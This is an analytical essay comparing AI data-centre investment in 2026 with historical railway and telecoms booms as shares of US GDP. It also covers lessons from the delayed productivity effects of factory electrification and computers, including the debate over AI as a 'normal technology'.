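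Investments from different eras are better compared as shares of GDP than in dollars. The American economy was much smaller in 1880, so a sum that looks small now was a large commitment then. IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026) puts American railway spending in the late nineteenth century at about $173 billion in today's money and the planned data centres at $10 trillion, nearly 60 times as much. As a share of GDP, the same article puts the railways at more than 2% over 20 years and the data centres at nearly 4%, less than twice as much.

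Converting a single old sum into today's money needs the same care. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, Ahamed (2026) says the banker Jay Cooke's promise to raise $100 million for one railway was equivalent to over $1 trillion today, relative to the world economy. But he also says that railway spending of $400 million a year was nearly 5% of American GDP, which implies a GDP of a little over $8 billion. Cooke's $100 million was therefore about 1.2% of American GDP, or some $380 billion on today's scale. The $1 trillion figure would be right only if the United States then produced about two thirds of the world's output.

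Investment as a share of GDP measures how much a country spends, which can differ from how much that spending adds to its output. National accounts subtract imports, so an American data centre full of foreign chips adds much less to GDP than it costs. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found in a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, that imports offset much of the gross investment in some quarters.

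### Where the railway percentages come from

Published figures for the railways differ widely, even for the same country. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, averages over a whole boom. His average for American railways was 2.4% in his draft of March 2026 and 2.2% by September, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Ahamed gives an average and a peak, while Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* gives only a peak. For earlier decades, the forum commenter tripletao quotes a working paper from the College of William & Mary.

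| Share of US GDP | Period | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Late 1800s | Average | CNA |
| 2.4% | 1865–1890 | Average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| About 2.5% | 1870s and 1880s | Average | Ahamed |
| 2.9% | 1850s | Average | tripletao |
| 4.3% | 1848–1854 | Average, possibly including earlier spending | tripletao |
| Nearly 5% | Early 1870s | Peak | Ahamed |
| 6.0% | 1870 | Peak | Tunguz |

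Averages over many years fall between 2% and 3%, and single-year peaks between 5% and 6%, so much of the disagreement comes from comparing averages with peaks. Columbia Business School made this mistake when it described a paper by its own professor, saying that AI's projected average of 2.8% was larger than the railway boom "at its peak". The paper compares averages for both.

The size of the railway investment also depends on the country. Britain was building most of its main lines at once in the 1840s, and railway construction took roughly 7% of its national income in 1847. The United States spread its building over half a century, so no single year stands out as much.

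The 6% figure is weakly supported. Tunguz took it second-hand from a 1960 book by the economist Melville Ulmer. Ulmer's railway study, *Trends and Cycles in Capital Formation by United States Railroads, 1870-1950*, starts in 1870, the year Tunguz names as the peak, so it can't show whether investment was higher the year before. Tunguz also gives the peak as $18 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices have risen about 25-fold since 1870, so that would have been about $720 million at the time, or nearly 9% of the GDP that Ahamed's figures imply.

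Peaks of 9% and even 20% also circulate online. When tripletao asked for the source of the 20% figure, the best evidence available was the working paper, which contains nothing close to it. There are two likely explanations. The investment adviser Alhambra Partners says that railways once made up roughly 20% of all American capital formation, meaning investment of every kind, and somebody may have repeated the figure without the words "capital formation". Or somebody may have misread a July 2025 remark that AI spending was 20% of the railway peak.

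Every figure in the table also depends on whether it measures gross or net spending. Gross spending on railways, for example, includes replacing worn-out rails, which net spending leaves out. If a country spends 3% of GDP on railways and a third of that goes on replacement, the net share is 2%. Writers who quote these percentages seldom say which kind they mean.

Economists reconstructed nineteenth-century GDP later from censuses, prices and business records. In a forum discussion, chromacity and bombcar (2026) question whether any such estimate captures total output when most people worked on farms. Families grew food and made clothes that they never sold, and if the estimates miss a fifth of what people produced, a 5% share of GDP should be 4%. One way to avoid this problem is to divide by total investment instead of GDP. On that measure, Alhambra's figure for the railways is 20%, and the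 figure for AI in 2026 is about 14%. This gap is much smaller than the gap between their shares of GDP.

### AI's share in 2026

Most estimates start with the capital expenditure of a few companies, meaning their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use five: Amazon ($200 billion forecast for 2026), Alphabet ($180 billion), Microsoft ($175 billion), Meta ($135 billion) and Oracle ($65 billion). The total is $755 billion, and they estimate GDP at $31.5 trillion, so the share is

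755 / 31,500 = 2.4%.

The choice of companies changes the share of GDP only slightly. Earthbound Report's *On AI and the railroads* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 2.1% for four companies, without Oracle. Adding xAI and four smaller firms that rent out AI computing would have raised the 2025 total by $38 billion, about 0.1% of GDP. An error in GDP matters even less, since an extra trillion dollars would lower the share from 2.4% to 2.3%.

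However, the 2.4% figure divides worldwide spending by American GDP. Epoch AI uses an American share of 70%, which puts American spending at $529 billion, or 1.7% of GDP. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports a higher American share from the research firm TS Lombard, more than 80% of $800 billion.

The companies also buy things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Wachter and Wachter use the five firms' 2022 spending of $155 billion as the level before the boom. Subtracting it gives a lower estimate of spending on AI, though a crude one, because ordinary spending may have grown since.

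| What we count | Amount in 2026 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure of the five firms, worldwide | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| The American 70% of it | $529 billion | 1.7% |
| The American 70% of the increase since 2022 | $420 billion | 1.3% |

However, Soto and colleagues point out that these firms increasingly rent data centres built by others, so the firms' own accounts understate the total. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so using financial years instead of calendar years also lowers the total when spending is rising quickly.

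Epoch AI does not use company accounts for most of its series on American data centre investment. It adds official figures for data centre construction to the part of computer spending that exceeds the 2015 to 2022 trend, then adds its own estimate for networking equipment. The series is closest in scope to the bottom row of the table, but it includes every builder, not just five. Construction is a small part of the investment, most of which goes on the equipment inside. IPM's article puts data centre construction at $85 billion a year by August 2026, under 0.3% of GDP.

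A comparison with American railway building should use spending within the United States, probably between 1.3% and 2% of GDP in 2026. The 2.4% figure better measures the strain on the companies, because they also have to pay for their foreign data centres.

### What changed after July 2025

The investor Paul Kedrosky made the comparison popular in July 2025. He put AI data centre spending, as a share of GDP, at around 20% of the railway peak (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also mentioned an estimate of 2% of GDP for 2025, but this can't be compared with the railway percentages because it included a multiplier for knock-on effects on the rest of the economy, which they do not.

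The 20% was reasonable at the time. The five firms spent $381 billion in 2025, or 1.2% of GDP, which is a fifth of Tunguz's 6% peak and about a quarter of Ahamed's. Their spending then roughly doubled in a year. By the same measure, AI in 2026 is at 40% of Tunguz's peak and about half of Ahamed's. It has clearly passed the telecoms boom, whose peak Tunguz puts at 1.2% of GDP and Wachter and Wachter at about 1.5%. (Ahamed's figure of nearly 5% for the same boom covers all spending on information technology.)

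The claim that AI has overtaken the railways comes from a forecast. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that one gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $41 billion. He expects American companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, at a cost of $7.5 trillion, and to spend another $2.8 trillion by then on projects that open later. The total of $10.3 trillion averages 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

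Spending was far below 3.63% in the first two years, so it would have to be higher in later years for the average to hold. Even if we count the five firms' worldwide totals of 1.2% and 2.4%, the remaining six years would have to average about 4.2%. The United States would need to spend close to Ahamed's railway peak every year until 2032.

The forecast has also risen since Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, which gave $8.2 trillion and 2.8%. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, reported $9 trillion and 3.22% in October, although the paper's draft of 4 September already had the higher figures. Anyone who quotes the forecast should give the date of the version, because the forecast rose within six months while the railway figures did not change.

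### What happened after the booms

In Britain in the 1840s, people bought railway shares with a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments. When the companies demanded the instalments, many shareholders had to sell. UnHerd describes "bruising losses" for speculators, and by 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their value. But the lines remained, and companies kept building. On Grübler's fitted curve, the British network almost doubled in length over the next ten years.

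The American crash did more damage to the rest of the economy. American stock markets were small, so railway companies raised more than three quarters of their money by selling bonds, and they owed interest whether or not they had any traffic. Many had duplicated existing lines or built in thinly settled states. Ahamed writes that by the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

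Cooke had promised his $100 million to the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. War between France and Prussia had unsettled the European investors he needed, and by early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railway his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time, though the line would take years to earn anything. On 18 September the big New York banks stopped lending to him and his bank closed. The stock exchange shut for ten days. Within two years a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and UnHerd counts around 18,000 business failures.

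Ahamed thinks the crash set the network back by about five years. Two smaller booms followed, and both ended in busts. Yet ITIF (2020) reports an estimate that American GDP would have been 24.8% lower in 1890 without the railways. This is far higher than Fogel's 2.7% because it counts gains that his method leaves out. Even on Fogel's figure, the railways were useful to the country that had lost money on them.

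The telecoms boom was shorter. Listed American telecoms companies raised their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Share prices then collapsed, and large carriers such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. In 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre-optic lines were in use.

The carriers had overbuilt badly, but the 97% figure exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than the fibre laid in it, so a sensible company lays many spare fibres at once. Engineers had also learned to send more signals down each fibre, which reduced the number needed. Later owners bought the cables cheaply and used them for the much larger traffic that eventually came.

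### Gildea's count of 200 booms

Gildea found that 75% of about 200 buildout booms ended in a bust. This is a better guide to how often such booms end badly than three crashes, which people retell because they were crashes. Warren and Gildea report that in the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The chance of a fall at least that large across all the booms is therefore half of 75%, or about 37%.

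Gildea's newsletter article with Warren leaves the exact definitions of "boom" and "bust", and the rules for choosing the technologies, to a longer study. These details could change the 75% figure a lot. If Gildea identified booms by sharp rises in share prices, for example, he would have missed industries that built steadily and never crashed, and this selection would partly explain a high rate of busts. Old failures may also be better recorded than old successes. No journal has reviewed the data, and the figure is a rough guide until other researchers have classified the same cases themselves.

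The sample is also effectively smaller than 200 booms, because a panic such as that of 1873 can bring down several industries at once. If all 200 were independent, the usual margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. If they contain only as much information as 40 independent cases, the margin is about 13 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% to 88%. Even at the low end of that range, a bust is more likely than not, provided that AI belongs in the set.

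### Chips, debt and customers

Kedrosky objected to his own comparison, arguing that chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, while railways last a century. Wachter and Wachter assume a four-year life for AI equipment, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this equipment makes up about two thirds of a data centre's cost.

Suppose three countries each spend $100 billion a year for ten years. The first builds railways that last 50 years, the second buys chips that last four, and the third builds data centres that are two thirds chips and one third buildings and power lines with a life of 30 years. Each asset loses value evenly over its life. After the tenth year's spending, the railways are worth $910 billion, the chips $250 billion and the data centres $450 billion. The same gross share of GDP therefore leaves about half as much behind when it goes into data centres. (The contrast is a little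 too sharp, because iron rails and wooden sleepers wore out within years. The embankments, tunnels and bridges lasted.)

The short life of chips is bad for whoever buys them after a crash, since at five years old they are far less useful than fibre of the same age. But it also limits how long a glut can last, because surplus chips would drop out of use within a few years if nobody replaced them. Surplus railway lines competed for the same freight for decades.

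The financing is becoming more like that of the railways. Until late 2025, the AI companies paid for their building almost entirely out of earnings, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five firms' capital expenditure to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to be more than their operations bring in. His March draft cites a Morgan Stanley projection that debt will cover about 40% of the investment needed by 2028. The railways' share was over 75%, so AI companies' earnings could fall further than the railways' before they could not cover the interest. But the 40% is an average, and debt makes up a far larger share of the funding for some projects.

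Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data centre project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, and their joint company borrowed $27 billion of the $30 billion cost. Meta will rent the site under a series of four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. It can leave when any lease ends, but must then make up the difference if the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. Under American accounting rules, neither the rent for later leases nor the guarantee appears among Meta's debts. The arrangement costs Meta over $5 billion in extra interest, and Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta pays this because investors value companies with few physical assets more highly.

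The bonds run until 2049, far longer than the chips' four-year life, but Meta seems to be using the money mostly for buildings and power, which last longer. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $30 billion is close to the cost of the buildings and power for a two-gigawatt site, without any chips. Lenders still depend on the chips indirectly, because an AI data centre is worth much less if nobody wants to fill it with new chips.

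Thompson notes that the US government backed the first transcontinental railway with loans and land grants, while private companies are paying for most of AI. Private investors have more reason than governments to stop spending when returns disappoint, so a bust could come sooner and leave less unwanted capacity.

The best argument against a crash like those of 1873 or 2000 is that AI already has customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. In past busts, by their account, companies built ahead of paying customers. They also calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. That implies yearly costs nearly four times as high as today's. If revenue grew by 30% a year, it would cover only 63% of those costs.

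Some of today's revenue may be less secure than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest buyers of computing, and they pay for part of it with money from investors, who could stop providing it. The revenue needed is even higher in longer forecasts. CNA reports that Van Nieuwerburgh puts it at $3.7 trillion a year by 2032. OpenAI and Anthropic together now bring in about $100 billion a year, and reaching $3.7 trillion would take growth of roughly 80% every year. Van Nieuwerburgh says that strong demand could support the whole buildout, and he doesn't claim that a crisis is imminent.

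### Losing money on a technology that works

In all three historical crashes, investors lost money but the technology did not fail. People who predict an "AI bust" often conflate financial losses with technological failure. EconoFact also separates two possible causes of a bust. Share prices can rise far above any reasonable value, or companies can build more capacity than their customers need. Either can happen even when the technology works.

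Gildea's 75% is a base rate for the first forecast only. His examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Bicycles became cheap and popular after their makers' shares collapsed. American utilities cancelled many nuclear plants and ordered almost no new ones for decades, but the finished plants kept producing electricity. Counting both as failures of the technology would be wrong for bicycles and partly wrong for nuclear power.

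People also make the opposite mistake when they defend a high share price by pointing to how useful AI is. Forecasting investors' returns requires different evidence from forecasting the technology's usefulness. An investor's loss depends on the price paid, the debt and how much of the benefit goes to customers and competitors. To judge the technology, we should ask whether people still use it after prices stop falling, and what it does for them. A bust could also limit the technology's usefulness by stopping research that would have led to better models.

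Kshirsagar warns in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that society may not benefit overall from this boom, whether or not there is a crash. He argues that in the earlier booms, the owners of the infrastructure could not keep all the gains from it. The short life of chips gives his worry some support, since a bankrupt AI company would leave its successors less usable equipment. But it would also leave trained models and published methods, which cost little to copy and don't wear out.

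### Inferring the boom from the spending

Wachter and Wachter try to learn from the investment without using a historical analogue. They assume that managers invest only when they expect to earn back the cost, and ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify what the five firms are spending.

They begin with the assets the firms owned before the boom. If equipment lasts four years, a quarter of it needs replacing each year. The firms spent $155 billion in 2022, so steady replacement implies a stock of 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. In the model, making AI *m* times as productive makes it worth owning *m* times as much equipment. The firms must then replace a year's worn-out equipment, buy the extra, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

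total investment = 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*).

Wachter and Wachter put total investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. Solving for *m* gives

*m* = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

On these assumptions, the firms are behaving as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. The AI sector made up roughly 3% of the economy before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. The paper also has scenarios in which one or two more jumps of the same size follow, adding up to 58 percentage points of extra growth. To represent maximum uncertainty, it assumes a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years and calculates the scenarios' probabilities from that. The investment data are evidence for the 2.7 figure but not for these probabilities.

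The estimate of 2.7 for *m* depends on uncertain inputs. Nearly half of the total is an estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the firms had issued formal guidance. If they spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, *m* would be 2.4. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, it would be 2.3. These changes matter less than the assumption that managers are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, and that firms competing for the same market may each build as if they will win it. Calculating *m* for each firm separately, as if it expected to be the sole survivor, still gives 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle.

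The method therefore measures what the builders expect, and history is still useful for judging how far to trust those expectations. A similar calculation in 1872 would have shown that American railway companies expected far more traffic. The traffic did come, but only after the companies had defaulted on a third of their bonds.

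## Estimating the delay before a technology changes work: electricity and computers

A technology can work and sell well for decades before it makes people much more productive. The standard example is the electric motor. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and it probably first drove factory machines in 1883, yet productivity in American factories did not jump until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why computers also seemed to be doing little for productivity. People who expect AI to change work slowly now rely on the same case.

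### From one shaft to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that the whole system ran from morning to night even when few machines were in use, and that a breakdown could stop an entire factory.

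Factory owners first used electricity to turn the same shafts. A visitor to a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found the motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. Other owners divided the shaft into short sections and gave each group of machines its own motor, an arrangement called group drive. Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, became common only after the First World War.

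The savings on power alone were tiny. Fuel made up between 0.5% and 3% of production costs, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so it lowered total costs by between 0.1% and 0.75%. Rearranging the factory brought much larger gains. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes above them and add a department without stopping the others. Factories no longer needed several storeys or heavy roofs. Manufacturers estimated in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers, though satisfied owners were probably the most likely to report their results.

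The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, but output per hour had grown by only 1.2% a year over the previous two decades. In the next ten years it grew by 5.6% a year.

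### Why factory owners waited

Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, long before most factories adopted it. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to take over nearly all large machine tools. But unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which several machines shared a motor, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers also still designed most machines for belts. Cheap electricity from power companies came late too. In 1909, 64% of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity the factories generated themselves, and by 1919 most of it ran on purchased power.

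David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to old factory buildings. A steam-powered factory that still worked was not worth scrapping, so owners added electric motors to it and got only part of the benefit. The investment boom of the 1920s let owners build new plants around unit drive.

They also describe a second cause of the surge, which had little to do with electricity. More than a million Europeans a year had been emigrating to the United States before 1914. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended this, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to a general cause, but both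 electricity and higher wages affected industry generally.

Records of individual factories could help to separate the two, but the original census returns no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses state reports on North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926. These reports are a useful substitute, though they cover only one state and stop before the surge ended.

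The delay depends on where we start counting. The productivity jump came nearly 40 years after the first factory motor, 20 years after motors supplied about 5% of factory power, and about 15 years after engineers had largely agreed on unit drive. A forecaster who applies "the electricity delay" to AI has to choose one of these starting points and consider what might speed AI's effect on work, as the immigration laws did for electricity.

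### Computers and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that somebody in 1900 could have said the same about electric generators. American productivity growth did pick up later, from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% over the following decade, but then it slowed again, so the gain didn't last nearly as long as David's comparison might have led people to hope.

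Economists had three explanations for the earlier disappointment: the statistics missed the gains, people had expected too much of computers, or firms needed time to learn how to use them. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later defence of David's comparison, argues that a general-purpose technology is likely to produce all three effects at once.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how learning to use a general-purpose technology can distort productivity statistics. A firm that adopts one also spends heavily on training, new procedures and reorganisation. National accounts mostly fail to record these intangible investments as output, even though they produce lasting value.

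Suppose an insurer's 100 employees handle 1,000 claims a month, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work. The other 90 handle 900 claims a month, so recorded productivity falls from 10 claims per employee to 9. The next year all 100 return to claims and handle 1,200 a month. Recorded productivity rises by a third, from 9 to 12, but it is only 20% higher than at the start, and part of that 20% is the return on the redesign, which was never counted as output.

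For a whole economy, the error in recorded productivity growth is roughly

error = (income share of intangible capital × its growth) − (output share of intangible investment × its growth).

Early on, firms increase their intangible investment quickly while they have little intangible capital, so the error is negative. Later, the investment levels off while the capital keeps contributing to output, and the error becomes positive. Recorded productivity therefore dips below the true path and then rises above it, tracing a J-shaped curve. Counting the intangibles that went with computer hardware and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official level.

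The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because of poor early figures. But an insurer whose redesign failed would show the same first-year fall, so we can't predict from the fall whether a rise will follow.

### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the history of electrification to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on their joint work, Narayanan divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages.

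| Stage | Example | Evidence to look at | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Scores on standard tests | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of people with and without the tool | Making a model reliable enough for real work |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
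| Adaptation | Software closely tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms |

Progress at one stage doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, without being able to do a lawyer's daily work. A law firm needs a product it can trust not to invent cases, then lawyers who know when to use it, and eventually perhaps a different way of charging clients. Narayanan compares this last stage to the redesign of factories and expects the whole process to take decades.

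Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the essay's more general claim that the easier a task is to test, the less it resembles complicated professional work. If the claim is right, test scores will keep making AI look closer to changing a profession than it is.

Narayanan adds that slow adoption can hold back invention too. He argues that developers have already used most of what a model can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing real work, as self-driving cars did over decades. This seems right for jobs where mistakes only show up in practice. It is less convincing for programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, without waiting for customers to adopt it.

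Narayanan's case study is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and they don't base this on any known ability that machines lack. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Radiology is only one profession, though, and people remember the example because the prediction failed so badly.

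### Users, hours and output

Narayanan relies on a 2024 survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, output per hour rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. The economists later reported that the share of working hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025, when about 55% of adults used it.

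A rough formula connects the three measures:

gain in output = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours × gain per hour.

Suppose half the workers in an office use AI for two hours of a 40-hour week and work 25% faster in those hours. Then 50% of workers use AI, but they use it in only 2.5% of the office's working hours, and output rises by about 0.6%. People can therefore make AI adoption look fast by quoting the first figure or slow by quoting the last. If the same workers then use AI for four hours a week, the gain in output doubles while the share of users stays the same.

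The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The Bureau had recently widened its question to cover every business function, so the lower figures from before that change aren't comparable. AI use grew by four points in those eight months, while electricity's share of factory power grew by fewer than three points a year between 1909 and 1919. This comparison exaggerates how quickly AI spread relative to electricity, because the Census counts a firm as a user even if one employee occasionally asks a chatbot, whereas a factory with one small motor added almost nothing to electricity's share.

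Larger firms have gone further. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits are an imperfect measure of output, because managers may find it hard to say how much of a year's profit came from AI, and competition can pass the benefit to customers. Still, it is striking that this share did not rise when so many more large firms were scaling up their use of agents.

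The productivity gains from both electricity and computers arrived at about the time the technology passed the halfway mark of adoption. Electricity supplied 53% of factory power in 1919, and about half of American workers used a computer in 1993. Two cases are too few for a rule, and the rule would also give contradictory results for AI depending on how adoption is measured. By the share of adults who use it, AI passed the halfway mark in 2025. By the share of firms, it would pass that mark between late 2029 and early 2031 if recent growth continued. By working hours, the measure closest to the one for electricity, it was barely a tenth of the way to the halfway mark.

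### More code than software

Programming is a good place to study the later stages because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who began using AI tools with others who had been similarly active a year earlier.

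The first generation of tools completes a line as the developer types, the second edits code alongside the developer, and the third works on a task alone. Commits, which are saved sets of related changes, rose by 40% with the first generation, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three. The table shows the effect of all three at each step towards a finished program.

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
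|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Requests for others to review and accept changes | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases, or versions packaged for users | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think that people have become the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. A low value means that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight, the output of one step is

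Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code and H the human effort. With X and H both at 1, output is also 1. Raising X to 2.8 gives an output of only 1.24, and even unlimited code would give no more than 1.26. But if the developers also find a way to double H, output reaches 2.27. A better code generator would therefore add very little in this example, while a tool that made reviewing easier would add a lot.

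More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either the extra apps were poor or people need longer to discover them, and the data can't yet separate these explanations. Similarly, research cited by Demirer and colleagues found that AI tripled new book releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

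The study is limited because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Some may have done so because they were about to start a big project, although the two groups showed no sign of diverging beforehand. An earlier randomised trial found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. The data also leave out most software that companies write for themselves, so they could miss useful gains there. MIT Sloan quotes developers who report doing in minutes what used to take a day. These reports could be consistent with the study's findings if that work was never what delayed the release.

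### AI needs no new wiring

The strongest practical objection to the electricity comparison is that offices can use AI on computers they already have. A factory owner needed motors, wires and cheap power, while the doctor in the AI Futures Project's example needs only a chatbot account. AI therefore avoids part of the delay that electrification faced, since electrification sped up after 1914 partly because power from utilities became cheaper.

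Narayanan answers that having access to a tool is different from using it well, and that people take time to learn. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. The share rose to 7% after the company released GPT-5, which could choose the model for them. Users had neglected a better tool available to them, as Narayanan would expect, but a change in the product then quickly increased its use.

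The Taftville mill also supports his argument. Putting a motor in the basement was fairly easy and left the looms where they were, but it brought few of the gains that later came from rearranging factories. Giving every employee a chatbot while the forms, meetings and approvals stay the same may be the office equivalent.

Critics also argue that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help to redesign the work. A model can map a firm's procedures, propose better ones, write the software that connects them and teach the staff. However, American factories already had access to good advice. Engineers had been debating unit drive in print since the 1890s, and in 1905 Detroit's electricity company offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them without charging for the engineering. Owners still waited until it was worth replacing their buildings.

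Offices have fewer buildings to replace, and are more often held back by old software, contracts, regulations and people who stand to lose from a change. AI could make replacing old software much cheaper, which is a difference from 1905. It can't make it as easy to get a regulator to accept a new procedure or a department to give up its budget. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for firms that are mostly software than for hospitals or courts.

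New firms could also avoid much of the delay. Utilities in the 1910s found it easier to sell electricity to manufacturers who were building new plants than to those who already had generators. A new firm today can likewise organise itself around AI from the start. If such firms take customers from older ones, work could change without the older firms reorganising.

The two camps also disagree about what drives the process. AI as Normal Technology bases its argument on how people and institutions respond, not on any one model. In September 2025 it warned readers who had come to agree with it because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood this argument. The AI Futures Project expects AI's own abilities, including its work on AI research, to set the pace. oliviahelens suspects that the slow view remains popular because people would like it to be true, which may be so but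 doesn't affect whether work will change slowly.

### What could settle the matter by 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so both slow and fairly fast change could seem to confirm their view. It is therefore fairer to choose the tests in advance. The share of firms using AI is a poor test, because at its recent pace the Census figure would reach roughly 37% to 41% by the end of 2028, which would fit both views. The measures below distinguish the two views better, although the exact cut-offs are a matter of judgement.

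| Measure in 2028 | Would favour the critics | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours that involve AI | Above 25% | Below about 12%, the result of adding two points a year |
| Effect of AI tools on software releases | At least a doubling, with more use of the new software | Still near 30%, however much code developers write |
| Firms founded since 2023 | Matching older rivals' output with far fewer people, and taking their customers | Hiring and growing much as earlier start-ups did |
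| Growth in US output per hour | Above 3.5% a year for two years, mostly in industries that use AI heavily | Near 2%, with no clear link to AI use |

Researchers should repeat the same survey questions and, for software, the same comparison of developers. Otherwise, a change in method could be mistaken for a change in AI. The output test should also include the comparison between industries, because a boom or a shortage of workers could raise productivity in every industry, as higher labour costs may have done in the 1920s.

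Fast productivity growth concentrated in the right industries would be strong evidence for the critics, but slow growth would be only weak evidence against them, because the J-curve predicts disappointing figures during the years of heaviest reorganisation. Hours of use and software releases should provide evidence sooner.

According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. To apply this test, the two sides would still have to agree on which tasks the assistant must do, how often it may fail and how much help the user may give it.

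## Combining several precedents into one forecast

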